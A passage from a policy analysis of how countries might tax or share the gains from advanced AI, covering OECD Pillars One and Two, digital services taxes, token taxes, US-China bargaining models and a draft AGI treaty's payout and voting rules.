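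Amount A has not taken effect anywhere. The cover note to the OECD's *The Multilateral Convention to Implement Amount A of Pillar One* describes the text as reflecting the consensus "achieved so far". Taylor Wessing's *OECD publishes Pillar One convention* names Brazil, Colombia and India as the countries with remaining objections. Negotiators missed their June 2024 target for signing the treaty. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump declared that the OECD tax deal had no force in the United States unless Congress adopted it.

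### The minimum tax and the American exemption

Pillar Two, the second part of the 2021 deal, sets a minimum tax rate of 15 percent for multinationals with revenue above €750 million. If an American group's affiliate earns 100 in a country that taxes it at 5 percent, that country has the first claim to the missing 10, through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't collect the 10, the parent company's country can. If neither does, other countries where the group has staff and physical assets can divide it among themselves, but countries where the group has only customers get none of it.

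This order makes the tax hard to abandon, even though it rests on national laws that any parliament can repeal. A low-tax country that dropped its top-up would lose the revenue without saving the company anything, because another government would collect the same amount instead.

The United States has largely removed that threat for its own companies. In mid-2025 Congress was considering higher taxes on investors from countries that applied the minimum tax to American groups. In June the G7, seven large rich democracies, agreed to exempt those groups from the second and third claims, and Congress dropped the proposed tax increase. The stated reason for the exemption, according to Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side by Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026), was that American law already taxes domestic and foreign profits robustly enough. On January 5, 2026, the OECD announced that the 147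 countries and jurisdictions in the negotiations had accepted the exemption. Other countries with similar taxes could also qualify, but RSM, an accounting network, noted that only the United States did on that date.

American groups still owe domestic top-up taxes, as the accounting firm EY (2026) explains. Ireland can therefore keep collecting 15 percent of the profit an American AI firm earns there. The OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* (2025) describes these domestic taxes as a "primary mechanism" for protecting local tax bases, particularly in developing countries. But if a host country now cut its rate for American groups, no third country could collect the difference. Only the US tax on foreign affiliates would limit the groups' saving. The deal includes a review of whether competition stays fair.

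Zorka Milin of the FACT Coalition, a campaign group, said in a statement quoted by Accounting Times that the exemption would let the largest American companies "keep parking profits in tax havens". The exemption does seem to make this easier, though the American tax and the domestic top-ups leave less room for it than there was before 2021. Austaxpolicy's *Inclusive Framework Releases Multilateral Convention to Implement Amount A of Pillar One* gives an estimate that the minimum tax would raise up to $200 billion a year, but this predates the exemption and is probably too high now.

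### Digital services taxes

Some governments stopped waiting for Pillar One and taxed sales instead. A digital services tax takes a percentage of a large company's revenue from local users, whether or not the company makes a profit. Governments that levy one argue that income tax treaties don't cover it. France introduced a 3 percent tax in 2019, and Italy, Austria, Spain and Britain followed, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. Britain's rate is 2 percent. More than a dozen countries have such taxes, according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (June 2026).

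Governments would need to rewrite their digital services taxes to capture much AI revenue. They designed most of these taxes for targeted advertising, search engines, social networks and online marketplaces. Most probably don't cover paid chatbot subscriptions, though some may cover chatbots that show advertisements.

Foreign companies don't necessarily bear the cost of a digital services tax. After Britain introduced one in 2020, Google added a 2 percent fee to advertisements shown there and Amazon raised its charges to British sellers by 2 percent. British businesses therefore paid part of the tax collected from American companies.

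The United States has opposed these taxes under presidents of both parties. USTR (2021), the US trade negotiator's office, found that six countries' taxes discriminated against American companies and considered tariffs in response. That October, the United States announced a truce with Austria, France, Italy, Spain and Britain, according to a chronology by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The five European countries agreed to drop their taxes once Amount A took effect, and the United States ended its trade actions in November. Amount A never took effect, so the taxes stayed. In February 2025 Trump told USTR to consider reopening the investigations, according to VATupdate's *US initiates review of other countries’ imposition of Digital Services Taxes* (2025).

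In June 2025, Canada cancelled its 3 percent digital services tax the day before the first payments were due, because Trump had broken off trade talks over it.

In June 2026 Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on French wine and champagne, and then on all goods from any country that imposed a digital services tax on American companies. The second threat came a day after the EU ratified a trade deal with the United States (Stan, 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*). Trump wrote that the tariff would "supersede" trade deals, signed or not, so a trading partner couldn't rely on a deal for protection.

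Britain's digital services tax, for example, brings in around £800 million a year, while the country sells roughly £60 billion of goods to the United States. If ministers believed the threat of a 100 percent tariff, even a small chance of it could outweigh the tax revenue.

Countries considering digital services taxes might not fully believe the US threat of tariffs. The US Supreme Court struck down many of Trump's earlier tariffs in February 2026, and the law used to replace them allows tariffs for only 150 days. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 permits longer-lasting ones, but only after an investigation. The administration has been willing to use Section 301. *Digital services taxes target of draft Section 301 actions, USTR says* (Hubacker, 2026) reports that in April the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said some Section 301 actions on digital trade were already "in draft".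 In July the administration used Section 301 to impose tariffs of 10 to 12.5 percent on dozens of countries, officially over forced labour, as the Chinese article *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？* (冯, 2026) reports. Trump also announced an investigation of the EU after it fined Google €890 million, so the risk of tariffs extends beyond taxes to fines.

### Promises in trade agreements and at the WTO

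The United States also asks trading partners to promise not to levy such taxes. In agreements signed in October 2025, Malaysia and Cambodia agreed not to impose digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies. They gave up a possible source of revenue from AI in return for better access to the American market. A government that breaks or renegotiates such a promise risks the tariffs that persuaded it to sign. The Supreme Court's ruling weakened that threat, and governments also have less to gain from keeping the promise since Trump claimed that a new tariff could override existing deals.

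In a separate agreement in 1998, members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) promised not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded software. *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026) explains that members had to renew this moratorium about every two years and couldn't enforce it through WTO disputes. The moratorium cost governments little in 1998, when few products crossed borders electronically. As digital trade grew, India, Indonesia, South Africa and others began to worry about lost revenue, and in 2022 they threatened to block the renewal.

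The moratorium expired in March 2026 at a conference in Cameroon. The United States wanted to extend it to the end of 2030, but Brazil and Türkiye would accept only two more years. USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) says that 164 members had agreed to the longer extension before Brazil and Türkiye blocked it. An October meeting ended without a decision on reviving it, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

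Smaller groups of WTO members have since made their own commitments. Jose describes an agreement among 67 members that includes a permanent ban on such duties between them, and a pledge by 23 members that began on May 8, 2026. Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) reports that the United States disputes the WTO head's authority to act as the official keeper of the 67-member agreement, and that other members have blocked its adoption into WTO law.

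A country outside these groups could now try to charge a duty on answers from a foreign AI model. But no WTO member ever imposed a duty on electronic transmissions, even when the moratorium lapsed after failed conferences in 1999 and 2003. Customs officers can't inspect a data stream as they would a container, and members never settled whether the moratorium covered the value of the content or only the transmission. For AI revenue, the moratorium's expiry probably matters less than the fight over digital services taxes, which don't have to be collected at the border.

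### The UN tax convention

Developing countries have long complained that rich countries dominate tax negotiations at the OECD, and they are now pursuing a tax convention at the United Nations. Bajpai reports that negotiators are meeting in Nairobi until December 10, 2026, and hope to submit final texts to the General Assembly in September 2027. The three drafts are a framework convention, a protocol on settling tax disputes, and a protocol on cross-border services, including digital ones. The services protocol is the most relevant to AI because it could let countries tax services that foreign firms sell from abroad.

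The UN tax convention's value would depend on what happened to existing treaties. In a joint submission described in Eurodad's *UN Tax Convention negotiations* (2026), campaigners and trade unions object that both draft protocols rely heavily on the current system of bilateral treaties and the prices that affiliates of the same company charge each other. They want "anti-lock in" clauses so that signing wouldn't prevent deeper reform later. Some governments want to require countries to renegotiate treaties that conflict with the convention, according to Law360's *Nations Defend UN Tax Pact Requiring Treaty Renegotiations*.

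A duty to renegotiate can bind only countries that join the convention, and the United States left the talks in February 2025. If it stays out, Germany would still have to respect its tax treaty with the United States or end it. The convention would help more with firms based in countries that joined. It could also help countries that have no tax treaty with the United States, like Kenya, by giving them a common design for taxes they can already levy. Using the same design might make each country less likely to be singled out for retaliation.

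### Token taxes

Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on the use of AI, called a token tax. It would add a percentage to what an AI company bills for the tokens a customer uses, and the money would go to the customer's country. The tax would apply only to AI companies above a revenue threshold and only to final consumption, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt. A firm couldn't avoid the tax by running its models on servers in a low-tax country.

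To enforce the tax, cloud companies would check developers' token counts against their own records. If they couldn't verify a count, the government would charge a standard rate for that kind of model, an idea borrowed from Norway's taxation of oil. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model's inner workings. Irwin and colleagues concede that the first two methods are unsolved research problems, so a government that started now would have to rely on the intrusive inspections.

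Much of this system seems unnecessary if the tax is a percentage of the bill. A tax office would then need to know only what customers paid, which it already checks for value added tax (VAT). Germany's 19 percent VAT, for instance, already applies to AI subscriptions that foreign companies sell to German households. The tax office would need to count tokens if the government charged a fixed sum per token. Revenue from such a tax would hold up better when prices collapsed, but governments would have to keep adjusting the tax for different models and languages.

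The tax base is also small. AI developers' consumer revenue worldwide was about $14.2 billion in 2025, so a 10 percent tax on it would have raised at most $1.4 billion for all countries together. Free chatbots would raise no revenue because their users pay nothing. Companies that run open-weight models on their own machines would also avoid the tax, unless governments tracked advanced chips through an international registry, as Irwin and colleagues suggest. Exempting business use leaves out a large part of the market, but there is a good economic reason for it, since taxing businesses' inputs discourages them from adopting useful tools.

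Who would bear a token tax depends on competition. If rivals had already pushed prices down to cost, AI firms would have to add the whole tax to the price, and local users would pay it. A monopoly would absorb some of the tax, about half in the simplest textbook case. So the tax would take the most from foreign shareholders if AI became a monopoly, and would otherwise work much like a higher VAT on one product.

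The revenue threshold could cause the same diplomatic trouble as digital services taxes, since most of the companies above it would be American. Irwin and colleagues recommend that a group of countries act together, and point out that the EU passed its privacy and AI laws despite American opposition. Those laws are an imperfect precedent because they didn't take a percentage of American companies' sales.

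### What a customer's country could collect

These rules give very different results for the same AI firm with €100 billion in revenue. Suppose the firm makes 5 percent of its sales, or €5 billion, in a country where it has no permanent establishment. Households account for half of those sales, and the country's corporate tax rate is 25 percent.

| Rule | If the firm earns €40 billion | If it breaks even | How the country could leave |
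|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tax treaty | 0 | 0 | Usually six months' notice |
| Amount A | €94 million | 0 | Not in force |
| Minimum tax | 0 | 0 | Repeal its own law |
| 3% digital services tax on all sales | €150 million | €150 million | Repeal its own law |
| 10% token tax on households | €250 million | €250 million | Repeal its own law |
| 20% VAT on households | €500 million | €500 million | Repeal its own law |

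The taxes on sales raise the most and don't require the leading country's consent, but local customers would probably pay much of them. VAT is the safest from retaliation because it applies to domestic and foreign sellers alike, though Trump has complained about it too. Revenue from these taxes wouldn't rise with a firm's profit unless its sales also grew. If AI firms became enormously profitable by cutting costs, their customers' countries would need something like Amount A to share in the gain, and Amount A can't take effect without the United States.

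## Why would a leading country agree to share with others?

American politicians have seen little reason to give up revenue through Amount A. A leading country might still share AI's gains in other ways, out of concern for poorer countries or to get something in return. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) examines both motives and defines benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up other countries' access to AI's economic and social benefits.

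### Motives and forms of sharing

Some supporters of benefit sharing mainly want to reduce poverty. Others care more that poorer countries can develop and regulate AI themselves, because a country that runs its hospitals and tax offices on foreign AI has to worry that the supplier will raise the price or cut off access. Governments of leading countries have more self-interested reasons, since sharing can help them win allies, open markets for their own firms and persuade other countries to follow safety rules.

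A leading country could share at any stage, from the chips that go into AI to the money that comes out.

| What it shares | Examples | Advantage for the recipient | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for building AI | Chips, data, training methods | It can develop its own systems | Chips are of little use without skilled staff, and could help a rival |
| Access to finished systems | Subsidies, lower prices in poor countries, open-weight models | It doesn't have to pay for development | Users need electricity and internet access |
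| Money | Foreign aid, a global fund, dividends from AI shares | It can spend the money on anything | Voters and shareholders may object |

AI firms might even profit from charging less in poorer countries. Dennis and colleagues note that in January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month worldwide, at least a fifth of average income in the poorest countries. Netflix and Microsoft already charge less in poorer places because they would otherwise lose customers there. But users in rich countries could disguise their location to get the lower price, and a firm that loses money on each user has little reason to cut prices further.

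The leading country could more easily afford to share money if AI made it much richer. The United Nations has long asked rich countries to give 0.7 percent of their national income in aid. For the United States, that would be roughly $210 billion a year now. If American income grew tenfold, the same percentage would come to $2.1 trillion, or $3,000 a year for each of the nearly 700 million people who live in extreme poverty. Americans would keep the other 99.3 percent of their larger income. But only five of 31 rich donor countries exceeded the target in 2023, so being able to afford a small share is not enough to make countries give it.

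### What sharing could buy

A leading country has a stronger reason to share if it gets something it wants in return. The United States, for example, needs the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers to help enforce its limits on chip exports to China, or the limits won't work. Sharing can also protect the country that does it. The United States gives other governments, including China's, data on satellite positions because a collision would scatter debris that endangers everyone's satellites. Defensive cybersecurity tools could be worth giving away for a similar reason.

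Dennis and colleagues also describe a larger bargain, in which countries that accept safety rules and help stop dangerous models from spreading get access to advanced AI. The precedent is Atoms for Peace, an American programme from the 1950s that offered civilian nuclear technology to countries that promised not to use it for weapons. It is a mixed precedent, because India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States.

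The leader could even pay a rival not to race. Suppose the prize is worth 1,000, and a country that is behind would have to spend 60 for a 10 percent chance of winning it. Racing is worth 40 to that country on average, so it would do better to accept a guaranteed 50. The leader would gain too, because paying 50 would raise its chance of winning from 90 to 100 percent, which is worth 100. Without a close rival, it could also spend more time making its systems safe.

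The leader would have to be careful about what it shared. If it shared technology that raised the rival's chance to 20 percent, racing would be worth 140 to the rival, and a payment of 50 would no longer be enough to make it stop. Paying countries to stop could also encourage others to start AI programmes just to get paid.

It therefore matters whether the leader shares only benefits or also power. Money, medicines and monitored access to a model make the recipient better off without giving it much more power over the leader. A copy of the leader's best model, offensive military technology or a veto over how the leader uses its AI would shift the balance of power between them. Very large payments could also shift it, because a country that received a trillion dollars a year could buy a great many chips.

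Sharing the benefits is probably enough to persuade other countries to do small favours, such as helping with export controls. A country that gave up its own advanced AI programme would want more, because it would have little left to bargain with if the benefits stopped. Access to AI over the internet is especially easy to withdraw, since the provider can switch it off instantly.

### Would sharing mostly serve the leader?

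Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, expect sharing to reinforce the power of the United States and China. They compare it to foreign aid, which big countries also use to compete for influence. But they think AI could have larger effects because fewer medium-sized countries can offer an alternative. Under earlier agreements on sharing genetic resources, poorer countries supplied material for medical research but usually did not get a fair share of the resulting products.

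Dennis and colleagues share some of this concern. A provider could require a country to use only the provider's cloud services, or forbid it from developing competing models. A country that came to depend on the benefits and then lost them could end up more vulnerable than if it had never received them.

The critics are probably right about who would set the terms. But the record on aid suggests that leading countries won't share much without a selfish reason, so sharing that serves the leader may still be the most a poorer country can get. How much a poorer country gets would depend on what it could withhold. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India could use its huge market to demand both access to the best models and help with building its own. The Netherlands has ASML to bargain with, but Malawi has much less, so strategic sharing could easily miss the countries that need it most.

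### A split agreed before anyone has won

Neither the United States nor China can be sure of staying ahead, which gives both a reason to share. In Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), Fin Moorhouse argues that they could insure each other by agreeing, before they know who will win, how to divide future resources.

Suppose two countries each have 10 units of resources today, and one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage. Without a deal, the winner will control 10,000 units and the loser will fall to 1. Moorhouse assumes both have logarithmic utility, so the value of *r* units is log₁₀(*r*). Each tenfold increase is then worth the same, so going from 1 unit to 10 matters as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

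If the United States wins with probability *p*, the gamble gives it an expected utility of

*p* × log₁₀(10,000) + (1 − *p*) × log₁₀(1) = 4*p*

The gamble is as good as a guaranteed 10^(4*p*) units. China wins with probability 1 − *p*, so the gamble is worth 10^(4(1 − *p*)) guaranteed units to China. At even odds, it is worth 100 guaranteed units to each country, while an equal split would give each of them 5,000.

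| US chance of winning | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 70% | 631 | 16 | 9,353 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Both countries prefer an equal split to the gamble as long as the American chance of winning is between about 8 and 92 percent. Outside that range, both still prefer some deal to the gamble, but the likely winner insists on more than half.

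At a 70 percent chance, the United States would gain from any share above 6.3 percent and China from any share above 0.16 percent, so many deals would benefit both, and the calculation doesn't determine which one they would make. If they divided the 9,353 spare units equally, the United States would get 53 percent of the total. A rule proposed by the mathematician John Nash, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains in utility, would give the United States about 69 percent. Negotiators could argue about the split for a long time, and each side could threaten to walk away from a deal that would make it better off.

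Delay would leave the two countries less to bargain over. Suppose the odds are even today, but both countries expect news next year that will put the American chance at either 10 or 90 percent. Either outcome would reduce the amount left to bargain over from 9,800 to 6,016. Moorhouse shows that waiting reduces this amount on average whatever the starting odds. The leading country may still want to wait for a better bargaining position, so its rival might have to offer it a larger share to sign now.

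### How much depends on the assumptions

The enormous gain from a deal comes mostly from assuming that losing would be a catastrophe and that extra resources matter much less to a country that already has plenty. Changing either assumption makes a deal less attractive.

| Assumption | What an even gamble is worth in sure units | US chances at which an equal split suits both |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic utility, winner gets 10,000 and loser 1 | 100 | 8% to 92% |
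| Logarithmic utility, winner gets 9,000 and loser 1,000 | 3,000 | 27% to 73% |
| Square-root utility, winner gets 10,000 and loser 1 | 2,550 | 30% to 70% |
| Linear utility, winner gets 10,000 and loser 1 | 5,000.5 | None |

With linear utility, the ten-thousandth unit is worth as much as the first. An equal split then gives each country 5,000 units instead of a gamble worth 5,000.5 on average, so neither gains from insurance. A deal could still be worthwhile if it prevented a disaster. If racing carried a 10 percent risk of leaving both countries with nothing, the gamble would be worth about 4,500 and both would again prefer to split.

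Logarithmic utility seems reasonable for a government that cares about its citizens' living standards, since people who already have good homes and health care gain less from an extra $10,000 a year than people who lack them. It fits badly if the government wants to be more powerful than its rival, because doubling a country's resources doesn't make it safer if the rival's resources double too.

Davidson points out that followers can copy the leader, so the winner may not take everything. If the loser could expect to keep a tenth of the resources, it would still have reason to want a deal, but the likely winner would demand more than half at much lower odds of winning than if the winner took everything.

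The two countries also don't have to agree on the odds as closely as Moorhouse assumes. With logarithmic utility, if each thought it had a 70 percent chance of winning, each would accept anything above 631 units, which leaves plenty of room for a deal. A deal becomes impossible only when both put their own chances above about 92 percent. With square-root utility, that threshold is about 70 percent.

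Such overconfidence could be hard to correct. The political scientist James Fearon pointed out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that governments know things about their own strength that their rivals don't, and have reason to exaggerate that strength to get better terms. AI makes this worse, because developers may have stronger models than the ones they have released. Proving how good a secret model is could also help the other side copy it.

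A larger problem is that groups within a country have different interests. American companies and their shareholders own most of the leading AI systems, so the US government couldn't promise China half of the future gains without taxing those owners or taking their property. The companies would have good reason to lobby against the deal.

Political leaders also have interests of their own. A president who leaves office in a few years could get credit for winning but might not live to see the benefits of a split that pays out over decades. A leader might also suffer less from defeat than the country would. If a comfortable retirement made losing as good for the leader as 1,000 units, a 50-50 gamble would be worth about 3,160 units to them instead of 100. Winning could also give the leader power at home that no treaty would provide.

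An equal split between the United States and China would leave the rest of the world with nothing. If each instead took 3,000 units and left 4,000 for everyone else, each would still get 30 times what the gamble was worth. But they would have no selfish reason to share with other countries unless those countries could affect who won or make the deal harder to keep.

### Why the winner might not pay

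Before the race, both countries could sincerely want to share and still have good reason to expect the deal to fail. Once one of them had won, it would have to give up 5,000 units to keep its promise. The loser would be too weak to punish it for breaking the deal, and damage to its reputation would hardly matter if it no longer needed other countries' cooperation.

Fearon used this kind of commitment problem to explain why countries sometimes fight even though both would prefer a peaceful division. Suppose two countries divide 100 a year for ten years. A war would let the winner take everything and cost each side 10 in total. In the first year they are equally strong, so war is worth 490 to each, compared with 500 from an equal division. From the second year, one of them will have a 90 percent chance of winning a war.

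War in the second year would be worth 800 to the rising country, out of the 900 still to come. It would therefore demand at least 800, leaving its rival at most 100. Even if the rival received the entire 100 in the first year, it could expect at most 200 from keeping the peace. The rival does better by attacking immediately, while war is still worth 490 to it. An equal division for all ten years would be better for both than war, but the rising country can't bind itself to accept one after it becomes stronger.

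Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that large, rapid shifts in power can cause several kinds of war. He applies the argument even to prizes that can't be divided. Two countries could avoid the damage of fighting by tossing a coin for such a prize, but the loser could still go to war.

Advanced AI could shift power between countries faster than almost anything before it. A country that expected to fall far behind might sabotage its rival's data centres while it still could. It would have less reason to do so if it trusted the rival's promise to share the gains. But the shift in power that made this promise valuable would also tempt the rival to break it.

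Moorhouse replies that a deal can be worth signing even if it might fail. This is clearly true if China gives up nothing by signing, because any chance of receiving 5,000 units is better than none. But the United States would probably want China to slow or stop its own AI programme in return. Suppose China gave up an even chance of winning the race in exchange for a promise of half the resources, and would get only 1 unit if the United States broke that promise. China would then need to believe the United States was at least 54 percent likely to keep it. If China had only a 30 percent chance of winning, 32 percent would be enough.

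The countries could also try to avoid having to trust a winner. Moorhouse suggests that they grow in step, with each side retaliating against small breaches before they become large ones. This would work only if each side could see what the other was doing, cared enough about future cooperation, and couldn't win through a single breach. The United States and the Soviet Union used a similar idea in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences so that both remained vulnerable to retaliation.

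AI progress is likely to be harder to track than nuclear missiles were, because satellites could photograph silos but a better training method can fit in a computer file. A country might secretly get too far ahead for others to retaliate in time. Moorhouse is unsure whether such a deal is possible but "more hopeful than not", partly because AI systems might help enforce it. Powell's argument gives much less reason to hope for a deal that depends on the winner's restraint, unless there is some new method of enforcement.

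### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a regular dialogue on AI and open a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet describing the dialogue's subject as "risks and benefits related to SI". SI stands for super intelligence, the term Trump prefers to artificial intelligence. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report.

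The summit's economic promises were about ordinary trade. The two governments backed lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and China said it would import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in both 2027 and 2028. China's statement, described in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), also covered the AI channel and the tariffs. Neither account includes any agreement to divide AI profits, computing power or ownership. The word "benefits" leaves room to discuss dividing these later, but it could as easily mean exchanging ideas about medicine.

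Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Scott Bessent said that the United States and China expected to share methods for testing advanced models (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). At the summit, Xi called for cooperation on safety, while Trump rejected global regulation of AI (*Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, Euronews, 2026). Bessent then told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). Ng describes the disputes over AI chips and export controls as unresolved (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

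These agreements were possible partly because each side had to give up so little. With an incident channel, both countries can keep their computing power and keep trying to win. The channel could still help with a larger deal later, if each government used it honestly and saw the other do the same.

The American lead in computing power makes a larger deal harder for now. Trump has said that beating China matters most in the AI race, and in September he was reluctant to add new restrictions that might weaken the American position. If his government put its chance of winning at 95 percent, it would want at least 63 percent of all future resources, even with logarithmic utility. It would also have to believe that China would honour the deal if China won.

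## What would a treaty dividing AI's gains contain?

A treaty dividing the gains from advanced AI would have to name the recipients, specify what each gets a share of, include a procedure for changing the shares, and set some penalty for countries that broke the rules. The philosopher William MacAskill covers all of this in a plain-English draft treaty, an appendix to Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He calls the note work in progress, doesn't plan to take the research further, and expects many of the details to be wrong. But the draft gives percentages, so readers can work out who would get what.

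The treaty would create an organisation, owned mainly by governments, to develop AGI. MacAskill uses that term for AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can, at any level of expertise. He calls the organisation "Intelsat for AGI", after the international body that built the first global satellite communications network. Its nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making chips. Other countries, including China, could join later, as could companies worth more than $1 trillion.

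### Dividing a trillion dollars

Suppose the organisation made a profit of $1 trillion in one year and paid out all of it.

| Owner | Share | Amount | Per person, if governments passed it on equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | $520 billion | about $1,500 |
| Eight other founders together | 15% | $150 billion | about $360 |
| Countries in good standing, by population | 5% | $50 billion | about $7 |
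| Countries in good standing, equally per country | 5% | $50 billion | from 19 cents (India) to $27,000 (Tuvalu) |
| Later buyers | 23% | $230 billion | depends on who buys |

The table assumes that the other 184 members of the United Nations are all in good standing. If the founders also drew on the reserved 10 percent, as the wording allows, the part divided by population would come to about $6 a person.

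The part divided equally by country would give each government about $272 million. That is about $12 for each person in Malawi, but $27,000 for each of the roughly 10,000 people in Tuvalu. A country could double its payment by splitting in two. It could also increase its payment from the other half by growing its population. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) warns that populations could grow very fast after AGI, perhaps because countries create digital citizens, and recommends fixed voting weights so that no country can seize power by increasing its population. The payments would need the same protection. For example, the treaty could use each country's population in an agreed year.

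If an ordinary American company earned the same $1 trillion, with today's tax rate and pattern of share ownership, the US Treasury would get $210 billion, American shareholders $645 billion and foreign shareholders $145 billion. The treaty would reduce the American total from $855 billion to $520 billion, plus the return on any shares that American companies bought. But the US government would get more than twice as much, so Americans who own no shares could do better under the treaty even though it gives almost half of the profit to others.

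Citizens would gain only if their government chose to share the money, because no clause obliges a state to pass its income on to them. The United States could spend the whole $520 billion on its armed forces, and a dictator could keep the $272 million. A treaty could require equal payments to citizens, or have the organisation pay people directly, but many governments would see that as interference.

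### Who pays, and who decides what counts as profit

The founders would have to pay for their equity in proportion to their shares, while the countries in good standing would get the reserved 10 percent free. MacAskill doesn't specify who would pay for that 10 percent. If the other owners did, the United States would pay 58 percent of the bill for 52 percent of the profit. He expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. The United States would pay about $578 billion of that, or $1,700 per American, before anyone received a dividend.

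The United States would also have a lot of control over how much profit there was to divide. Votes are proportional to equity, and most decisions need a simple majority, so its 52 percent is enough to win them. Major decisions, such as which company gets the contract to develop AGI and when to deploy a model, need two-thirds. The organisation's prices, the contractor's fee and the amount of profit reinvested are not major decisions. The United States could therefore decide on its own to pay an American contractor generously, or to spend most of the year's earnings on new data centres, half of which would be on American soil. The other owners would then get 48 percent of whatever was left. A safer treaty would define profit, set a minimum payout and make the contractor's fee a major decision.

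Existing AI companies could work for the organisation, but it would own the models they built. Member countries would need its approval before training any model with more than 10^27 arithmetic operations, though it could change that limit. MacAskill hopes that companies would want to take part because the organisation would pay for training runs several times larger than they could otherwise attempt. But the draft includes no compensation for the companies' shareholders. Investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion in November 2026, and they presumably expect higher returns than it could provide by working as a contractor.

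### Who could change the shares?

If a decision needs a fraction *T* of the votes, anyone with more than 1 − *T* can block it. Amending the draft treaty takes two-thirds of the votes, so just over a third can stop an amendment. The United States, with 52 percent, could therefore block any amendment it disliked, including a cut to its own share. The other owners could block an American proposal only if enough of them voted together.

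The poorest countries' share would be the easiest to take away. The nine founders would hold 67 percent of the votes, just over the two-thirds needed to change the shares. If they all agreed, they could cut the reserved 10 percent to 1 percent and keep the difference. The other owners would together hold 33 percent, a third of a percentage point too little to stop them.

Company shareholders get no votes, which could make the United States stronger still. If the count leaves out their shares, the American share of the vote rises whenever a company buys equity. Once companies owned 22 of the 23 percent on sale, the United States would have 52 of 78 votes, exactly two-thirds, and could amend the treaty alone. It might also be able to do this at the start, before anyone had bought the 23 percent. In his summary of the plan, MacAskill avoids this by also requiring two-thirds of the founders,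 or six of the nine, to agree to major decisions. The treaty text leaves that rule out, and it wouldn't protect countries that aren't founders anyway.

The United States already has this kind of protection at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble. A member's votes depend mostly on its quota, and Boston University (2025) explains that changing the quota formula takes 85 percent of the votes. The United States has about 16 percent, so it can block a change alone. Redistributing all quotas by the current formula would cut the American share of votes to 13.99 percent, ending the veto, and raise China's from 6.08 to 13.84 percent. Boston University calls this option a non-starter. When members agreed in December 2023 to increase the IMF's resources, they kept the existing shares, and Lawder and Shalal report that Congress failed to approve even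 that increase. The United States has a similar veto at the World Bank, where it held 16.05 percent of the votes in the main lending arm in April 2026, according to the World Bank's *United States* page.

Small countries can get a veto only if the rules don't depend on size. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) describes two examples. ITER, an international fusion power project, requires unanimity to change how members share its costs, but uses weighted votes for other matters. The International Seabed Authority, which governs deep-sea mining, requires its council to agree unanimously on how to distribute the benefits. But the Authority also refused to weight votes by size, and the United States never joined.

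An AGI treaty could combine the two approaches by weighting votes for most decisions and requiring the recipients' consent to any cut in the reserved 10 percent. Those countries could vote separately, and a cut would need the support of a majority of them. Alternatively, the treaty could set the threshold for changing that clause above 90 percent of the weighted vote, but this would work only if almost all of the recipients stayed united. In either case, a single large country might offer some recipients side payments to agree to a cut.

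*Voting Rules in International Organizations* (Posner and Sykes, 2014) concludes that every major voting system is unsatisfactory in some way, because it is hard to protect members' interests and still let the organisation make decisions efficiently. This trade-off matters less for an AGI organisation's payments than for the rest of its work. A veto over when to deploy a dangerous model could stop the organisation from acting in an emergency, whereas a veto over cutting poor countries' income would mostly keep the payments going.

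### Good standing and exclusion from trade

A country outside the organisation would be in good standing if it hadn't tried to train a model above the limit without permission, and hadn't launched cyberattacks or other aggression against members. Besides its part of the 10 percent, it could buy access to the organisation's models and trade in products made by AI. Members would promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty, and to give it "a fair share of newly-valuable resources", though the draft doesn't define "fair". The resource clause could be the most valuable in the treaty if those resources included most of the solar system.

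Countries not in good standing would get none of this, and members would exclude them from all AI-related trade. If AI helped to make almost everything, that could amount to a near-total embargo. It would hurt Malawi far more than China, which has its own models and a huge domestic market.

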